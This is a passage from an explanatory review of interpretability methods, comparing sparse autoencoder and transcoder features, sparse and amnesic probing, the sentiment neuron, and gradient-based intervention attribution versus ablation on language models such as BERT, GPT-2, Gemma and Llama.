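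Nelson and colleagues found a gap in their original proof while formalising it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their condition on the variety of codes was too weak, because the varied codes also had to share a set of active latents in the second SAE. The revised version uses a stronger condition.

They tested three modifications to a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents. AbsTopK allows negative activations, so opposite directions don't need separate latents. iSAE also adds a training penalty that favours the RIP, and iSAE-ME adds an encoder that computes the code in several steps. The table gives the results on Pythia 160M. The overlap of active latents is their Jaccard similarity after matching two SAEs trained with different seeds.

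| SAE | Mean squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents | Sparse probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.909 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.907 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.908 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents agree, and 0.631 means about 31. None of the modified SAEs beats TopK on both error and overlap. The theory-based penalty reduced the overlap from 0.631 to 0.526, although it helped a separate algorithm that computed codes from the same dictionaries. But on simulated data from 4,096 known, randomly chosen directions, the overlap was 0.113 for TopK and 0.997 for iSAE-ME. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation difficulties explain most of the remaining instability on real activations.

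Sparse probing accuracy barely differs between the four SAEs, even though the overlap varies widely. A researcher can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether another training run would have produced the same latents.

### Probing with different columns

If SAE latents were closer to a model's concepts than its raw activations are, probes trained on them might work better, especially when training data are scarce or noisy. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 binary classification tasks using Gemma 2 9B. Their baselines used the model's hidden activations and included logistic regression with a squared penalty, whose predictions do not depend on the choice of axes. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together.

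With ample, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. They also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression when labels were randomly flipped, a setting where validation scores are unreliable. On eight tasks whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

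Some of the selected latents were irrelevant to the task. For one probe that detected the phrase "living room", the eight latents that best separated the classes included one described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the latent for mentions of living rooms improved the AUROC on altered examples by 0.024.

These comparisons remove one argument for trusting the columns, since SAE probes don't predict better than simpler ones. But they don't show that SAE latents fail to match the model's features. The SAE probes used at most 128 latents, while the baselines could use the whole activation vector, including information that the SAE's reconstruction loses.

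In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made a more even comparison, with one feature per probe. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a sparse set of learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. On the same 113 tasks, single neurons had a higher mean AUROC than single transcoder features in all eight models tested. The difference ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 against 0.845) to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780).

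For each task, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the layer with the best test score, which inflates the results for both kinds of feature. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the probes used all neuron activations or only the largest ones.

Transcoder features did better than neurons at detecting 1,500 specific two-word phrases, although the neurons' mean AUROC was already 0.988. Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked which text in a general corpus activated each selected feature most strongly. For 75.6% of the phrases, the transcoder feature's top example contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. The neurons separated the phrases from the chosen negative examples but were not specific to the phrases, much like the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found. The choice between neurons and transcoder features changed which features a researcher would regard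 as meaningful far more than it changed the probe's score.

### What agreement between dictionaries would show

Neurons and transcoder features overlap more than these comparisons suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its encoder and decoder closely match the same neuron. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of one transcoder's dictionary but 63.8% of its activations. When the researchers retrained their own transcoders with another seed, most of the features that reappeared were neuron features.

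| Transcoder width | Shared between two seeds | Shared and also neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. The total of 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer counting positive and negative activations separately. At the largest width, however, slightly more than half of the shared features were not neuron features, so matching neurons can't account for all of the agreement.

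A feature that reappears across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of initialisation, so it is a better candidate for a probe. A researcher can also check whether a second dictionary leads to the same selection, provided the two dictionaries have independent starting points. In TopK transcoders, features that did not match a neuron stayed fairly close to their random initial directions, with a median similarity of 0.48, so two runs with the same seed could agree on them without having learned much. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised the encoder along neuron directions, the share of features that resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two runs initialised this way would probably agree, partly because the researcher chose their starting directions.

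High scores on other tests don't show that the features are well defined either. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs kept near their random initial directions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Disagreement is harder to interpret. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs yield different mechanisms, the mechanisms can't both be correct. But the two SAEs might contain different parts of a longer list of real features, which would explain why many unmatched latents are interpretable. If the list were short enough for the larger SAEs to cover, their overlap should increase with size, but Paulo and Belrose found that it decreased. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not necessarily the only one.

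Zhou and Klindt compared four vision models and found that, in every pair, neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts in the other model. The pattern was weaker in language models and not statistically significant in recordings from two macaques. Agreement between networks can't come from a shared seed, but it may come from the images or texts rather than from internal similarities.

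Even perfect agreement between SAEs would not show whether their features affect the network's output, because a standard SAE learns only from the activations of one layer. It would learn the same dictionary from two networks that are identical up to that layer, even if the French latent affected the output of only one of them.

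## The case that only interventions identify the features a network uses

Sparse regression and probing select features that help to predict a label, but the network may make little use of them. The earliest well-known test of whether a network uses such a feature involved a single neuron, which researchers at OpenAI found with an L1 penalty in 2017.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network updated a running state of 4,096 units as it read. They then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the final state to separate positive from negative reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reported that the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". On IMDB film reviews, a threshold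 on just one of those units was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that one number held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) retrained the classifier with and without the sentiment neuron on four sets of reviews. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

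| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered performance by at most 0.66 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including that neuron, so the other units must hold plenty of information about sentiment.

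However, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from the classifier's inputs and left the network intact, so their result concerns only what a classifier needs from the activations. Radford and colleagues had edited the network itself, holding the neuron at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. The neuron therefore influences the network's output, even though a classifier can do without it. Testing whether the network can also do without it would require holding the neuron at a neutral value and measuring how much worse the network predicts real reviews.

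### Amnesic probing

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing research between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information present in activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed such information from BERT's activations to test whether the network used it. BERT is a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

To remove a property such as part of speech, they train a linear probe for it and delete the directions it uses. For a single unit vector w, this replaces each activation vector h with h − (wᵀh)w. They then train a new probe on what remains, delete its directions, and repeat until no linear probe is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This also removes redundant copies of the information, which would remain if they deleted only one selected neuron.

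The table shows results for removal from BERT's last layer. Before removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
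| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe can easily detect where phrases start from BERT's representations, but BERT predicts words just as well after that information is removed. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much removing a property affected word prediction, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

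The phrase-start result applies to a narrow setting. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and Elazar and colleagues removed the phrase-start information only after the final layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. These effects are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if BERT used phrase boundaries.

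### Intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues replace the question of whether a network uses a feature with a quantity that a researcher can compute. The researcher first chooses an output F(h), such as the log-probability of the correct answer, where h now collects the activations at every token position except the first. The researcher also chooses an edit Δ(h), the vector to add to those activations. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

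α(Δ) = E[Δ(h)ᵀ∇F(h)],

where ∇F(h) is the gradient, the list of slopes of F with respect to each activation, and E is the average over prompts. This is the first-order effect of the edit, meaning the change in output if F kept the same slopes all the way along the edit.

Suppose an edit adds 0.1 times the decoder direction of a French latent. If the gradient's inner product with that direction is 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, the edit's first-order effects are 0.2 and 0, and its attribution is their average, 0.1. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, whereas zero-ablation subtracts the latent's contribution at each position, so its edit is large where the latent is strongly active and zero where it is inactive.

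Attribution takes little compute because the gradient comes from one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. But the result applies only to one output, one edit and one collection of prompts. For example, a latent that has no effect on the answer to a geography question may strongly affect the next line of a poem.

### Why observed activations do not determine the attribution

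Take two neurons and two prompts. On the French prompt both neurons have activation 1, and on the English prompt both have activation 0. The network's output is 1 on the French prompt and 0 on the English one. For any number t, the function

F_t(x) = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂

fits these observations exactly, because F_t(1, 1) = t + (1 − t) = 1 and F_t(0, 0) = 0.

Suppose a researcher raises neuron 1 by one unit and leaves neuron 2 alone. The output changes by t, so it stays the same if the network computes F₀, rises by 3 if it computes F₃, and falls by 3 if it computes F₋₃. A researcher who has only the activations and outputs for these prompts gets the same correlations, differences in means and lasso solutions in all three cases, so no such statistic can reveal the size of the effect or even its sign.

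Raising both neurons by one unit changes the output by t + (1 − t) = 1, whatever t is. Observation determines this effect because the two prompts differ in the same way. The functions disagree only along (1, −1), a direction in which the prompts never differ. Raising neuron 1 alone moves the activations partly in that direction, so its effect depends on t.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let V be the set of all weighted sums of differences between observed activation vectors, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to V. Choose an observed activation x₁ and define

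F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁).

For every observed x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F_ζ agrees with F. But its gradient differs from that of F by ζ everywhere, so the attribution changes by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū has any component outside V, the attribution can take any value, depending on the choice of ζ. Guo and colleagues state the result for classes of functions that are closed under adding linear functions. It does not apply if a researcher has good reason to rule out such additions.

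With n prompts, V has at most n − 1 dimensions. Guo and colleagues compare at most eleven prompts with one another, and for the median latent, the part of a steering edit outside V has more than 99.9% of the edit's length. Almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would give a similar figure, so this result is little evidence about the latents themselves.

More text would help in principle. If activations had a continuous distribution over the whole space, unlimited data would determine F, and therefore its slopes, throughout a region. Continuity also makes the lasso solution unique for any number of texts, but recovering every slope of F from data would take far more texts than there are dimensions.

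### Three sources of the gap

A probe makes an implicit prediction about an edit. Let the score of a latent be the inner product of its decoder direction with the activations at the final token, and let β be the least-squares slope of the output on that score. If an edit changes the score by an average of 0.5, the probe implies that the output will change by 0.5β. Guo and colleagues call this the probe-implied change, ρ(Δ), and prove that

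ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e.

The Stein residual s arises when F is curved, because the probe's slope comes from a line fitted across prompts, while the attribution uses F's slopes at individual prompts. The residual is zero if F is linear or if the activations have a non-degenerate normal distribution.

The omitted-variable term c arises because other activations correlate with the score. The probe's slope includes their effects, but the edit changes only the activations the researcher chose. Sometimes the omitted activations are at other tokens. For example, a probe on the final token predicts that ablating a latent that never fires there will have no effect, even if the network depends heavily on that latent earlier in the prompt.

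The last term, e, is the covariance between edit and gradient. Ablation makes its largest edits where the latent fires most strongly, and the network may be unusually sensitive on those prompts. Multiplying an average edit by one slope leaves out this covariance. Steering always applies the same edit, so e is zero.

Guo and colleagues give an example of each term, including the earlier example with two equal coordinates. The table also shows the average effect of making the edit.

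| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s = −2 |
| Two coordinates, always equal | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ | e = −½ |

In the last row, the probe predicts the effect of the ablation exactly, while the attribution overestimates it by a factor of two. Changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1 on half of the prompts and leaves the other half unchanged, so the average effect is −½. The attribution is a first-order estimate based on the slope at x = 2, which is steeper than the average slope between 2 and 0. Disagreement between a probe and an attribution is therefore not by itself evidence that the probe has mispredicted an ablation.

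### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one published SAE on one layer of the residual stream. Eleven tasks covered factual recall, word puzzles, patterns given in the prompt and arithmetic. A typical prompt is "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task.

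They fitted the slopes within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Without this grouping, a probe's slope would mostly reflect differences between answers, because between-group differences made up a median of 63% to 82% of the ungrouped slope, depending on the model.

Guo and colleagues chose some of the latents using FDFI, a test of feature importance that allows for correlation between latents. For a second comparison, they took the ten latents per task with the largest slopes. The ratios in the table are the reciprocals of the medians they report.

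| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope relative to attribution, FDFI latents | 22 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Slope relative to measured steering effect, largest-slope latents | 132 | 272 | 400 | 298 |
| Ablations with the right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with the right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

Noise explains part of the ratios, because a slope estimated from a few prompts can be large by chance. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true slope equals the attribution. For the FDFI latents, noise alone would make the typical estimated slope about 4 to 15 times the attribution. The observed ratios of 22 to 36 are clearly larger, but they overstate the systematic gap. Units matter too, as they do for the lasso, because a slope is a change in output per unit of score. Latents whose scores barely vary can therefore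 have enormous slopes, and choosing the largest slopes favours them.

A close match between attributions and steering is expected when the edits have tiny effects, because a gradient predicts tiny changes almost by definition. For the 380 latent-task pairs chosen by slope, steering changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%. The attribution had the right sign for every pair, and its median size was within 0.1% of the measured effect. Larger edits are more informative. When Guo and colleagues moved each FDFI latent by as much as its highest observed activation, attributions still had the right sign in 95% to 98% of cases, compared with 65% to 83% for slopes.

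Probes do not systematically predict the wrong sign, even though their success rate of 17% to 35% on ablations is worse than a coin toss. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and a probe on the final token predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there. They also fitted probes to scores averaged over all tokens, which nearly eliminated the zeros. These probes had the opposite sign to the attribution in 40% of cases for GPT-2, about half for the two Gemma models and 17% for Llama. The results for GPT-2 and Gemma are still poor, but much of the reported difference comes from using only the final token.

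Probes predict the direction of steering effects better when the data are clear. Among the FDFI latents whose slope and steering attribution both differed significantly from zero, the two had the same sign in 114 of 141 cases. Among the latents with the largest slopes, the signs matched in 58 of 80 cases. A researcher who used one of these large slopes to predict the direction of a small steering effect would be right about three quarters of the time, but the slope would greatly overestimate the effect's size.

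Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the models with a second SAE of a different width, and the slopes were again more than 100 times as large as the attributions. The gap is therefore not specific to one set of latents, which matters because retraining an SAE changes many of them.

### Which latents to choose

Probes can also rank the wrong latents first, which matters more than mispredicting the size of an effect. For the language task on Gemma 2 9B, FDFI ranked one latent first of 39, but ablating it changed the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

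Their comparison of whole sets is stronger evidence. For each task, they used each of several rules to choose up to ten latents, then ablated each set on prompts the attribution rule had not used. The table shows the size of the average effect on the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations.

| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
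| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference in means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Largest slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Attribution beat correlation and slope in all 28 combinations of model and task, the difference in means in 24, and FDFI in 23. However, FDFI did better on average on Gemma 2 2B, and attribution's overall advantage over FDFI was not statistically significant when Guo and colleagues allowed for variation between tasks. The largest slope did worst, and it is also the rule whose predictions the paper analyses in most detail. The difference in means, the simple filter favoured in sparse probing studies, matched attribution on one model and fell well short on the other three.

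Latents can have a large effect on the answer for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. The attribution rule would readily include such latents, because it chose sets to change the log-probability of the answer as much as possible, in either direction.

### How much of the argument applies to sparse regression

The non-identification result covers the lasso and every k-sparse probe, since both take only activations and labels as input. In the example with two neurons, a lasso without an intercept gives them a combined coefficient of 1 − λ (for λ below 1), which it can split between them in any way that doesn't give them opposite signs. If the network computes F₃, the true slopes are 3 and −2, so no lasso solution can match them.

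Even a unique lasso solution can select a feature the network does not use. In the earlier decoy example, where y = X₁ + X₂ and X₃ correlates with both, the lasso selects X₃ alone over a wide range of λ. If these variables are neuron activations and the network outputs X₁ + X₂, editing X₃ does not change the output.

The measured ratios don't transfer in the same way, because Guo and colleagues fitted least-squares probes with one latent at a time. An L1-penalised probe with many latents shrinks its coefficients, which would reduce the ratios, and it accounts for some of the correlated latents that a single-latent probe omits. The factors of 30 and 300 are therefore not estimates of the error of a lasso coefficient. But the experiments also favoured the probes, because the probes predicted the model's own output. A probe for French normally predicts a human label for the text, and the slope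 of that label need not match the slope of anything the network computes.

The attribution is local, so it can also mislead. The FDFI latents allowed 28 tests of whether the attribution could identify the latent in a task with the largest steering effect per unit of movement. With steps of one standard deviation, it ranked the right latent first in all 28 tests. With steps equal to each latent's highest activation, it did so in 16, and with steps five times larger, it did so in 5, when chance would give about 3. The same limit appears in ablations on the two Gemma models, where gradient predictions usually had the right sign but their correlation with the actual effects across prompts and latents was only about 0.6.

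The uncertainty in the two-neuron example also disappears when the researcher uses the network's weights, because they define F and a backward pass gives its slopes. The theorem limits what a person can learn from a table of activations and labels, which is all that a regression uses, so it is a reason to use the weights when they are available.

### What an ablation can miss

Ablation measures an effect directly, with no first-order approximation, but a zero effect need not mean that the network makes no use of the feature. Suppose latents A and B both have activation 1 on French text, and the output is

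F = min(1, A + B).

Ablating either A or B alone leaves the output at 1, because the other latent is enough to keep it there. Ablating both lowers the output to 0. Gradient attribution also gives zero for both latents, because the function is flat at A = B = 1. A researcher who tested the latents one at a time, by either method, would conclude that the network used neither. Gurnee and colleagues offered this kind of redundancy as one explanation for why ablating their gender neurons barely affected a model's answers.

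A network can also rebuild information that an ablation removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers could presumably recover the part of speech from what remained.

The opposite error occurs when an edit does general damage. Removing the 585 directions that encode the finer parts of speech lowered BERT's word accuracy by 82 points, but removing 585 random directions lowered it by 38. For grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of 768 dimensions, and the 30 that remained would be too few for almost any function to work well. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but removing as many random dimensions lowered it by 82. Edits can also remove related information, and in this case giving BERT the correct grammatical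 labels and retraining its output layer restored accuracy only to 74%.

Even a small edit can produce activations that never occur naturally. In the two-neuron example, every text gives both neurons the same activation. Ablating neuron 1 on the French prompt produces (0, 1), so the result depends on how the network behaves in a state that never arose in training. Replacing the activation with its average, ½, doesn't solve the problem, since (½, 1) never occurs either. An edit that stays within the normal range, such as lowering both neurons together, can't show which neuron matters, and the researcher could have predicted its effect from observation.

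The strongest objection to treating interventions as decisive is that the only edits that can separate two perfectly correlated features push activations outside their natural range. If F₃ is the true function, neuron 1 has a slope of 3 and neuron 2 a slope of −2, and both are facts about the network. But on every real text the two effects combine into a slope of 1, and it is debatable whether "the network uses neuron 1 three times over" describes anything it does in practice. The separate slopes matter for steering, because the researcher will be making such edits, but the joint effect may be the only one that matters for explaining ordinary behaviour.

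### Selection as a source of candidates

Advocates of sparse probing can accept most of this and reply that they use selection only to choose candidate features for intervention. This approach has precedent, since Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron with an L1 penalty before they used it to steer the model.

A shortlist is useful because attribution does not reveal what a latent represents. A latent that strongly affects the probability of "Turkish" might respond to Turkey, to languages in general or to the end of a sentence, and finding out requires looking at the texts on which it fires. Saving computation is a weak reason for a shortlist, because once a backward pass has produced the gradient, its inner products with the decoder directions give the steering attribution of every latent, even for the 131,072 latents of the SAE on Gemma 2 9B.

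Shortlists are also useful for testing combinations. A shortlist of sixteen latents has only 120 pairs, compared with about 8.6 billion among 131,072 latents, so a researcher can ablate every pair on it to look for redundancy.

How the researcher builds the shortlist therefore matters. A latent that never fires on the final token has only zeros in a table of final-token activations, so a regression on that table cannot select it. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, close to a third of the FDFI latents never fired on the final token but had non-negligible ablation attributions. FDFI found them because it averages over tokens.

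Sparse probes tend to leave out redundant features, which is a bigger problem here. In the example above, a one-feature probe selects either A or B, and ablating only that feature has no effect. The researcher also needs the feature that the probe discarded. The largest selected set, the members of a correlated cluster, or a list of near-ties therefore provides better candidates than the sparsest solution, and the researcher should ablate the alternatives together as well as separately.
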